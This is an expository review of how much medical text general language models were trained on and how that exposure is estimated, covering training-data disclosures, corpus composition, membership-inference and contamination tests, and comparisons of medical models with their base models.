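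*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, one of which concerns the mix of subjects in the training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the indicators had changed and some of the companies were new. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a model's exposure to benchmark questions is no easier to check than its exposure to medical text.

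Companies that release weights can still disclose little else. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Meta and Alibaba make Llama and Qwen, whose training data Oh and colleagues tried to infer from ECG scores.

### Closed models

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary that follows an official template, and enforcement began in August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade the EU summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports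 mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of the template's three ranges. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It describes other public datasets in broad terms, such as "scientific and technical content", and lists only the types of the main websites it crawled, including academic and research repositories.

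Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and mentions Common Crawl, mathematical data, software code and "acquired physical texts". The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* assessment faults the summary for describing no individual dataset besides Common Crawl.

Neither summary mentions medicine, so the summaries cannot show that one of these models had more medical data than the other. The models may still have trained on medical text, because web archives and research repositories contain a lot of it and the physical texts could include medical textbooks.

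The template also has a section for data other than text, images, audio and video. Neither company declared anything in it, so neither reports ECG or EEG recordings as a separate kind of data. However, each reports more than a billion images, some of which could be pictures of ECGs.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions medical research, but as something the company's systems help to advance. According to Orr, copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to reveal little. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

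### Open weights with undisclosed data

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected what developers had published about the training data of several models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Text tokens | Developer's description of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 15 trillion | a new mix of publicly available online data |
| Qwen 2.5 | up to 18 trillion | large-scale and high-quality, with no exact sources |
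| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | diverse, with more mathematics and programming than before |
| Mistral 24B | not given | no explicit details |

None of these descriptions gives the amount of medical text. Disclosure is also incomplete for newer releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

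Developers of specialised models usually disclose more about the medical data they added than base model developers disclose about their original corpus. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral are medical versions of Llama and Mistral. Vladika and colleagues report that they were further pretrained on abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and full articles from its companion archive, PubMed Central. If the base models had already been trained on many of the same articles, comparing BioMistral with Mistral measures only the effect of training on them again.

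MedGemma also belongs in this group. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) classify it in *MeditronFO* as an open-weight model that lacks the public data and training pipeline needed for a full audit. They also borrowed the MedGemma developers' method of showing a language model five existing medical questions and having it write a new one. Like Med42's exam questions, the resulting questions would teach medicine and the answer format together.

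A model can score well on documentation even if its training data is not public. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates 39 models on 21 documentation criteria drawn from the AI Act. Gemma 3 27B, the base model of MedGemma 27B, scored 31 out of 42, above the average of 26.9, although Google has not published the model's training corpus. Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38.

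### What open data makes possible

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues set out to build medical models whose data anyone could inspect. They chose Apertus, OLMo and EuroLLM as base models and assembled 600,361 medical training examples, partly from seven public question-and-answer datasets. Before training, they searched the examples for text that overlapped with the benchmarks they planned to use.

The search led them to remove 4,197 examples, including 2,856 that matched MedMCQA and 1,000 that matched PubMedQA. Almost all came from the public question sets, which medical AI developers commonly use. The overlap was only 0.7% of the corpus, but it was large compared with benchmarks of a few hundred or a few thousand questions. Outsiders could not have run the same search for a model whose training data was undisclosed.

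Open data also lets researchers look for particular documents. Vladika and colleagues checked whether OLMo 2 had been trained on the systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises the evidence on medical treatments. They identify the model's pretraining corpus as Dolma, an open collection of about 3 trillion tokens. Dolma includes papers from Semantic Scholar, an academic database that indexes Cochrane's reviews, and the reviews also appear on many of the web pages in Dolma. The researchers concluded with high certainty that the model had been trained on them.

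### How much medical text general corpora contain

Medical text has been a deliberate part of general corpora for years. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 sources into an open English corpus for training general language models. PubMed Central made up 14.40% of it and PubMed abstracts another 3.07%, or 17.5% together. Developers later used the same two sources to specialise BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA.

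Papers from Semantic Scholar make up 70 billion tokens of Dolma, or about 2.3%. They cover all the sciences, so the medical papers must make up a smaller share. Dolma also has medical pages in its web portion, which is 35 times as large as the Semantic Scholar portion.

The company Essential AI measured the medical content of web text more directly. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl in which a small language model labelled every page by subject, type and quality. A filter for scientific medical pages found 433 billion tokens:

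$$\frac{433 \text{ billion}}{24{,}000 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.8\%$$

Although this share is small, it amounts to a lot of text. For comparison, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) introduces FineMed-de, a German corpus of 10 billion tokens built to turn general models into medical ones. Training a general model once on all of Essential-Web would use 43 times as much medical text as FineMed-de contains.

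| Corpus | Text counted | Tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | PubMed articles and abstracts, including repeats | about 69 billion | 17.5% |
| Dolma | scientific papers in all fields | 70 billion | 2.3% |
| Essential-Web | scientific medical web pages | 433 billion | 1.8% |
| FineMed-de | German medical web pages, for continued pretraining | 10 billion | – |

The Pile's token count is an estimate from its size in bytes, using the average of 0.29 tokens per byte that Gao and colleagues report. The Pile has by far the highest share of biomedical text, but Essential-Web has about six times as much biomedical text in total.

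If 1.8% of Llama 3.3's 15 trillion training tokens were medical, it was trained on 270 billion tokens of medical text. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because Meta may have filtered its web data differently or added medical sources. Still, only very unusual filtering would leave a general model of this size with little medical text. When a specialised model beats a general one, the likely difference in their data is that the specialised model was trained on more medical text, in a different form or later in training.

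### How researchers count medical text

The simplest way to estimate how much medical text a corpus contains is to count by source label, as in the figures for The Pile. This takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But it counts the laboratory biology in PubMed Central along with the clinical medicine, and it omits medical pages in the web portion of The Pile, such as a hospital's advice page. If the web portion of Dolma were 1.8% medical, this method would miss about 45 billion tokens of medical text there.

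Another method is to search for keywords. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma for the exact name of Cochrane's journal, "Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews", and got 144,493 hits. A hit may be a full review or a single line in a list of references, so the count does not measure how much medical text Dolma contains. Keyword searches are better for comparing how often particular items occur. When the researchers searched for the titles of individual reviews, older reviews generally had more hits.

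For web pages without useful labels, researchers train a classifier to recognise medical text. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Precision is the share of the documents it flags that really are medical, and recall is the share of all the medical documents that it flags. Low precision makes the count too high, and low recall makes it too low. If both are known for the corpus in question, one can correct the count:

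$$N_{\text{medical}} = N_{\text{flagged}} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Doll and colleagues built FineMed-de by training a classifier to find medical documents in the German part of FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web pages. They had the language model Mixtral label about 260,000 of the documents as medical or not, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the labels. The smaller model classified all 427.7 million German documents and flagged 7.3 million (1.7%) as medical.

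On test documents, the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80. If it did equally well on the full corpus, about 6.9 million of the 7.3 million flagged documents would be medical, and these would make up 80% of the medical documents in the corpus. The corpus would then contain $7.3 \times 0.95 / 0.80$, or about 8.7 million, medical documents, and the raw count of 7.3 million would be 16% too low.

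However, the classifier's precision is probably lower on the full corpus. Medical documents made up 18.6% of the test set, a far larger share than the classifier found in the full corpus. When medical documents are rarer, there are more non-medical ones to flag by mistake for each medical one, so precision falls even if the classifier has not changed.

The test set had about 4,900 medical documents and 21,500 others. With a recall of 0.80, the classifier would find 3,920 of the medical ones. A precision of 0.95 then implies about 206 false alarms, or 0.96% of the non-medical documents. At the same rate, the classifier would produce about 4.1 million false alarms on the full corpus, more than half of everything it flagged. Its precision would be 44%, and the corpus would contain about 4 million medical documents instead of 8.7 million.

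This lower estimate is not reliable either. Doll and colleagues also ran the classifier on a random sample from the same German corpus, and it flagged only 0.89%. At the test set's false-alarm rate, it would have flagged 0.96% by mistake alone, so the rate on ordinary web pages must be lower. The 0.89% is also about half the share flagged in the full corpus, and the sample, at 10 billion tokens, was too large for chance to explain the difference. Checking a few hundred flagged documents by hand would give a better estimate of precision. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed documents are scattered among 420 million others.

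The count also depends on how "medical" is defined. Doll and colleagues told Mixtral to accept only documents that were "both medical and high quality", and to exclude news stories not written by medical experts. A newspaper article about a new diabetes drug would not count, although a language model could learn from it. Three people checked 100 of Mixtral's labels and found a precision of 92%. One page that it wrongly accepted was about the nutrients in tiger nuts. The classifier's precision and recall measure agreement with Mixtral's labels, so they do not reflect Mixtral's errors.

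Doll and colleagues accepted a document only if the classifier scored it at least 0.9, because they wanted to keep non-medical text out. That makes sense for building a training corpus, but a lower threshold might be better for measuring how much medical text a corpus contains, since missing a medical document then matters as much as wrongly including a non-medical one.

The 433 billion medical tokens filtered from Essential-Web have similar problems. The filter required pages to show reasoning and be technically correct, so it excluded much of what people write online about their health. Essential AI compared labels from the larger model used to train its small labelling model with those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random pages. Agreement, measured with a variant of Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for a page's subject but only 0.52 for technical correctness. Using the subject labels,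 Essential AI found 98% of pages from trusted mathematics sites and 96.5% from trusted programming sites, but it reported no such test for medicine.

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports that an older corpus, TheBlueScrubs-v1, was built by using a simpler classifier to extract 24 billion medical tokens from a web corpus of 627 billion. That is 3.8%, about twice the share in Essential-Web. The choice of classifier may explain some of the difference, but the source corpora also differ, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the medical share of the web as a whole.

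### What a list of sources leaves out

Even a complete list of sources would not show how much medical text a model was trained on, because developers often repeat material they consider valuable. The two PubMed sources make up 13.3% of The Pile's stored text but 17.5% of the text in a single pass through the corpus, which includes them twice and most ordinary web pages once.

Filtering can have a larger effect. When Essential AI added a filter that favours pages resembling instructions and explanations, the medical text in its corpus fell from 433 billion tokens to 205 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, but they could have kept very different amounts of medical text from it. They also run their own web crawlers, and Orr points out that outsiders do not know how these find and prioritise pages.

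Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, is harder still to trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote about 63% of the examples in the final corpus of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, and it wrote the answers, but not the questions, for the rest. Anyone can read these examples, but the medical knowledge in them comes partly from gpt-oss-120b's own training data, which is not public. A medical model with fully open data can therefore still depend on a closed corpus.

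For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using synthetic data to fill gaps in subjects where specialised training data is scarce. It also reports working with "experienced professionals" to create examples of real-world knowledge work. These may have included doctors, but OpenAI does not specify their professions.

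## Testing a model for signs of what it was trained on

Researchers who cannot inspect a training corpus can still test the model. They can measure how probable the model finds a text, have it complete or reconstruct a benchmark question, alter the question and see whether the score falls, or compare its scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. Researchers check these tests on open models such as OLMo, where they can search the training corpus to see whether it contains the text.

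### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular text, called a member if so, was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so the simplest test computes the text's average log-probability per token:

$$L_M(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_M(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, and $p_M$ is the probability that model $M$ assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If $L_M(x)$ is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the text is a member of the training data.

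Some texts, such as the consent statement in a journal article, are so easy to predict that they score highly even if the model never saw them. More refined tests try to correct for this. Some subtract the score that a second model, called the reference model, gives the same text. Others adjust for how well the text compresses, compare it with slightly reworded copies, or average only the least probable tokens.

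Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five such tests on Pythia, a family of models trained on The Pile. The non-members were texts from The Pile that the developers had held back from training. On PubMed Central articles, the best test reached an AUC of 0.559 for the largest model, and the simplest reached 0.506. No test exceeded 0.6 on any source except computer code.

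Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models train on a huge corpus roughly once, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also share a lot of wording with seen ones. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen PubMed Central articles also occurred in the training data.

Earlier researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7, but they had often taken members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia articles, their best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The test was now partly detecting the articles' dates. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Das and colleagues, whose classifiers beat the reported results on several benchmarks without using the language model.

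Later studies removed this shortcut. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on wording, and where possible on date and quality, until a classifier that saw only the texts did no better than chance. The best of 18 tests then reached an average AUC of 0.68. Without the matching, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in either direction. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) used a stronger method that takes much more computation because it involves training many reference models. Its AUCs also stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

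How well these tests work depends heavily on the kind of text. Averaged over the eight more effective tests, Shi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.50 for academic papers and 0.88 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They did not test medical exam questions, but these are short and uniform like GSM8K problems, so they may also be easier to detect than journal articles.

Banaei and colleagues ran a randomised experiment. OLMo's developers publish the exact order of its training data, so the researchers could repeat a late stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They used the original OLMo model, which had trained on neither document, as a comparison.

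Training on a new document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, beyond any change in its partner. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document detected 31.4%. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the simpler test's flags would be false alarms.

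Testing many documents together works far better. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had likewise argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the method works on language models only with several documents at once. But 13 pairs are enough only when there is a near-identical model to use as the reference. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs when they instead used the published model from before this training stage. Outsiders have no near-identical version of a closed model, and often cannot see its token probabilities.

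A high score for one text on these tests proves little. If a benchmark's questions consistently score higher than comparable questions that the model cannot have seen, that is good evidence that the model saw the benchmark in training. A negative result is weak evidence that it did not, because the tests miss most texts that a model saw only once.

### Completing and reconstructing a question

Another test gives the model the first half of a benchmark question and asks for the exact second half. In guided completion, the tester does this once with the benchmark's name in the prompt and once without it. If the model completes the question more accurately with the name, it has probably seen the benchmark.

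A long, word-for-word completion is strong evidence of exposure, since nobody could guess an invented patient's exact age, symptoms and blood results. A failed completion is much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the text. When Shi and colleagues tried guided completion on OLMo 2, it did no better than chance at distinguishing texts in the model's training data from unseen ones (AUC 0.49).

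In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models from six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, which has 303 cases written for doctors preparing for licensing exams. They used twelve of the models for most of their analyses.

The models showed almost no word-for-word recall. In 2,160 attempts to complete questions, they came close to the original wording ten times when the prompt named the benchmark and four times when it did not. Average similarity to the original was nearly the same under both prompts.

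In the researchers' main test of memory, each model saw only a question's answer choices and had to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result meant the same as the original. The researchers left out PubMedQA because its choices are always yes, no and maybe. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the remaining 2,576 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%.

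A model can sometimes guess a question from its answer choices, so reconstructing one question in four doesn't necessarily mean it memorised that many. The choices for the MedQA question about the marathon runner were four muscles that all attach to ribs, so a good anatomy student might guess what it asked. Nananukul and Kejriwal had two AI raters examine 120 of the accepted reconstructions. Both judged that 107 could have come from the choices and textbook knowledge, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The lack of distinctive details is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because the prompt had told models not to invent patient details.

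The models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Even if memory caused this whole difference, it would add little to the total scores, because the models could not reconstruct most of the questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, scored 89.6% overall and 88.0% on the questions it could not reconstruct.

Reconstruction also does not explain the gaps between models. Qwen 3.7 Plus led Llama 3.1 8B by 26.8 points overall and by 26.4 points when each model was scored only on the questions it could not reconstruct. This comparison is approximate because the two models failed to reconstruct somewhat different questions. The 7.4-point difference may not come from memory at all, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. On the same question, models that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly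 than models that could not.

A successful reconstruction could come from either memory or medical knowledge. A model can also fail to reconstruct a question that was in its training data, so these figures cannot rule out benchmark exposure.

### Changing the question

If a model has only memorised which option is correct, changing the question should lower its score. But a change can also make the question harder for a model that has memorised nothing.

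Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and had Claude Sonnet 5 mark the free-text replies. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this drop comes from losing the chance to guess. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options:

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.823$$

Then $k$ is 76.4%, so blind guessing would explain about 6 of the 31 points. Some questions also make little sense without their options, such as a MedMCQA item that asks only for the true statement about a particular baby tooth. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from models that can recognise the right answer or eliminate wrong ones but cannot produce it unaided.

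The two medical models lost the most when the answer choices were removed, with MedGemma 4B falling by 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B by 37.6. MedGemma 27B was 1.2 points ahead of Mistral Large 3, a much larger general model, with the choices but 8.6 points behind without them. Researchers who tested only with the choices might credit medical training with a lead that disappears when they are removed.

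Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models rely more on the answer choices, but two models from one developer are weak evidence for that. A general model, Qwen 3.5 9B, lost 36.8 points, and on MedBullets it lost more than either MedGemma model. As in the ECG study, nobody tested Gemma 3, MedGemma's base model, so it is unclear whether MedGemma's losses come from the medical training or the base model.

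Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, altered questions on a larger scale. They collected more than 38,000 exam questions in Polish and English, altered 26,077 of them, and tested 21 models. They made four kinds of change:

- Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, the model had to list every correct statement itself.
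- Where an option read "answers C and D are correct", they removed it and required the model to select both answers.
- They replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".
- They removed the options and asked an open-ended question.

On the first three kinds, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. Most other models lost more than Qwen3.5-122B in English, but fewer than half did in Polish.

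To check whether contamination could explain such losses, Lasik and colleagues used a multiple-choice test described in *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023). The test gives the model a benchmark question alongside three copies with some words changed, and the model must pick the original or answer "none of these". The share of originals it picks, corrected for models' tendency to pick certain answer positions, estimates contamination. The researchers gave six models 200 questions from each of three years of Polish medical and dental exams. The table shows the estimates for 2015 and 2026, most of them ranges, beside the losses on altered questions.

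| Model | Estimate, 2015 exams (%) | Estimate, 2026 exams (%) | Loss in English (points) | Loss in Polish (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 6.6–15.5 | 4.7–9.5 | 52.0 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5–18.0 | 13.5–18.0 | 47.8 | 42.8 |
| Meditron3 70B | 9.5 | 11.0–13.0 | 42.5 | 25.5 |
| Bielik 11B | 17.0–24.5 | 12.5–23.5 | 40.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 8.6–9.5 | 9.6–10.5 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
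| PLLuM 12B | 13.5–19.0 | 18.0–20.0 | 27.9 | 26.2 |

The estimates do not match the losses. MedGemma has some of the lowest estimates and the largest losses, while PLLuM, a Polish general model, has high estimates and the smallest loss in English. (PLLuM got only about 35% of the original questions right, so it had less to lose.)

Lasik and colleagues conclude that contamination was limited. They point out that the estimates were not much lower for 2026, although they should have been if models had memorised the earlier exams. But this pattern also casts doubt on the quiz. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so the model cannot have been trained on the 2026 exams. Unless those exams reused old questions, the quiz's estimate of 13.5–18% for Llama 3.3 is a false positive. Shi and colleagues found that the same quiz performed at chance on OLMo 2, so a low estimate is not good evidence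 that a model is uncontaminated either.

The losses have simpler explanations than memorisation. Listing every correct statement is harder than choosing one of five combinations, and a model's answering habits also affect its score. MediPhi, a small medical model, gained 3.8 points on the altered Polish questions because it chose "None of the answers is correct" too readily.

A drop in score is better evidence of memorisation when the change to the question doesn't affect its difficulty, such as reordering the options or changing the patient's age by a clinically insignificant amount. If the score doesn't drop, the model is probably not relying on the exact wording or position of the answer, though it could still have seen the question in training.

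### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on questions published after its training data ends. If it does worse on these than on older questions, the older ones may have been in its training data. If it does equally well, contamination probably isn't adding much to its score, assuming the two sets are equally difficult.

That condition is hard to meet. All fourteen models in the November 2026 study scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. MedBullets is newer, with questions posted since April 2022, but most of the models are from 2025 or 2026 and could have been trained on both sets. A more likely explanation for the lower scores is that MedBullets is harder.

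Models can also score lower on newer questions because of what they know about medicine. Vladika and colleagues used a language model to turn the objectives of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and early 2024 into 16,501 questions, and to extract the answers from the reviews' conclusions. Models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the training cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years earlier.

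Memorised questions cannot explain it either, because the questions were new. Older reviews appear more often in OLMo's corpus, so models may have had more training on their findings. If so, a tester could easily mistake the effect of domain exposure for contamination. The questions on newer reviews may also have been harder.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help to separate these explanations. If two models answer the same set of questions, and one scores lower on those from 2023 onward while the other scores lower only on those from 2025 onward, difficulty alone cannot be the cause if each drop starts when that model's training data ends. The model with the later cutoff might still be benefiting from newer medical knowledge rather than from having seen the questions.

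### Why domain exposure is harder to detect

A benchmark is a fixed list of texts, so a tester knows what to look for, but medical knowledge has no such list. For example, the fact that naloxone reverses an opioid overdose appears in textbooks, patient leaflets and news stories, and a model can learn it from all of them without memorising any one page.

Tests that check for an exact text in a model's training data can miss even close variants of it. Duan and colleagues took Wikipedia and arXiv texts that the Pythia models had trained on, and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, two of their tests flagged between 2.3% and 8.2% of the altered texts. A model could therefore have learned a textbook's contents from a paraphrase without the tests flagging the textbook.

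The Pythia results also show that a model can test negative despite having trained on a lot of medical text. The Pile, Pythia's training set, contains many biomedical papers, yet the tests could barely distinguish the PubMed Central articles the models had trained on from those they hadn't.

Banaei and colleagues detected an effect of domain exposure that complicated their experiment. Most of the text they inserted came from arXiv papers. The retrained model assigned about 4% higher probability than its twin to the tokens of other arXiv papers, which neither model had trained on in this experiment. Inserting a paper raised the probability of its own tokens by only about 2% more. When the researchers compared 13 of the papers they had left out with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

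This effect causes errors in membership inference, but it is what a researcher studying domain exposure wants to measure. Banaei and colleagues could measure it because they compared a model with a twin whose training was almost identical apart from the inserted documents. Qwen and Llama also differ in other ways, so if one of them assigned a higher probability to cardiology papers, its training data might not be the reason.

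## Medical models compared with their own base models

Unrelated models such as Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that the cause of a gap in their scores cannot be isolated. A medical model differs from its own base model in far fewer ways. Med42 v1, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 70B with further training on medical material. The two models share an architecture, a parameter count and their original pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference in their scores.

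Researchers who compared medical models with their own base models got different results. Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that the medical models seldom beat their base models, but Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Medmarks* that most did. The two teams tested different models and used different methods.

### Choosing prompts and counting wins

Jeong and colleagues tested ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The language models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were built on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral 7B. They answered 13 sets of medical knowledge questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine MMLU subjects, and eight sets of questions about clinical notes. The vision-language models answered eight sets of questions about medical images.

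A model's score can depend on trivial details of the prompt, and a format that suits one model may not suit another, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They drew ten formats at random, which varied details such as the heading before the question and the brackets around the option letters, and added one of their own. For the three-shot setting, they also drew ten sets of three solved example questions, which made $(10+1) \times 10 = 110$ combinations. For each model, they tried the combinations on up to 500 questions that were not in the test, then used the best one for the test. Zero-shot prompts have no examples, so there were at most 11 formats to choose from in that setting. If a medical model's developers had recommended a complete format, the researchers kept it.

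They measured the difference within each pair as relative accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{medical}}(x)=y]-\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{general}}(x)=y]\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is its correct answer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A question counts as +1 if only the medical model gets it right, −1 if only the base model does, and 0 otherwise. The average over all questions is the medical model's accuracy minus the base model's.

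Suppose the medical model correctly answers 100 of MedQA's 1,273 questions that the base model gets wrong, and the base model correctly answers 80 that the medical model gets wrong. The medical model's relative accuracy is then 20/1,273, or 1.6 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain such a lead, Jeong and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 1,273 questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between the models. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results formed a confidence interval. The medical model wins if the whole interval is above zero, loses if it is all below zero, and otherwise ties. In this example, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 3.6 points, so the result is a tie.

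Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison more sensitive. In the example, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. If each model had scored around 60% on a separate set of 1,273 questions, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

Two models can still tie when one is better than the other, because the nine MMLU subjects have only 100 to 310 test questions each. If the two models disagreed as often as in the example, one would need to lead by more than 7 points to win on medical genetics, the smallest subject.

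### Few wins before fine-tuning, small gains after it

The table gives the share of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost. Each comparison is one pair of models on one set of questions.

| Questions | Setting | Win (%) | Tie (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | zero-shot | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge | three-shot | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Medical knowledge | fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
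| Clinical notes | zero-shot | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes | three-shot | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Clinical notes | fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |
| Medical images | zero-shot | 6.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Medical images | three-shot | 6.3 | 81.3 | 12.5 |
| Medical images | fine-tuned | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

On knowledge questions in the zero-shot setting, the medical models won 8 of 89 comparisons and lost 31. Chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses if no pair really differed, so some of the wins are probably real, but there are far more losses to explain. (The researchers left out comparisons where a medical model's training was known to include the benchmark's questions, which removed all the Med42 models from the knowledge tests.)

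BioMistral 7B was the only medical model that beat its base model more often than it lost on knowledge questions in both settings. With three examples in the prompt, it won on six of the 13 sets and lost on none. But on clinical notes, it lost on two of three sets.

Many of the losses came from the way the models answered. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the output to the permitted option letters, the medical models' loss rate on three-shot knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their win rate barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.2%. The medical models had therefore become worse at giving usable answers, but fixing this did not reveal a general advantage in knowledge.

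The medical models did show an advantage after fine-tuning. The researchers trained both models in each pair on questions from each benchmark, so that both had the same practice with its format. The medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons on knowledge questions and lost none. BioMedGPT-LM had lost on 12 of 13 knowledge sets in the three-shot setting, but after fine-tuning it won on three of four.

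The average gain was only 1.6 points. The jump in the win rate makes the gain look larger, partly because the fine-tuning experiment left out the small MMLU sets. The remaining sets had at least 500 test questions, so the bootstrap could detect smaller differences.

The medical models showed no comparable gain on clinical notes, where 91% of comparisons ended in a tie after fine-tuning. Most of these models had trained mainly on journal articles, not hospital notes. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned only a small set of added weights in most of the models, and acknowledge that updating all the weights might give different results.

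The image results are weaker evidence. They come from two pairs of models, and five of the eight datasets have only 25 test questions, so a single answer changes the score by 4 points. After fine-tuning, the only significant gain was 3.5 points for Med-Flamingo on PathVQA, a much larger set of questions about pathology images.

### How a shared prompt can favour the medical model

Jeong and colleagues also repeated the comparisons using a prompt chosen only for the medical model, which they gave to both models. In the earlier comparisons, Clinical-Camel 70B, a medical version of Llama 2 70B, beat Llama 2 on none of the 11 three-shot knowledge datasets and lost on four. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical-Camel, it won on six and lost on none.

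The best formats were nearly identical. For one MMLU subject, Clinical-Camel's best format put asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2's put three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. The instructions and questions were the same, although the solved examples could differ.

Researchers can exaggerate the benefit further by counting every lead, however small, as a win. With both shortcuts, the medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images. If the ties on knowledge questions had split evenly, the win rate would have risen to about 37% without any change of prompt. On that assumption, the shared prompt accounts for somewhat more than half of the increase on knowledge questions.

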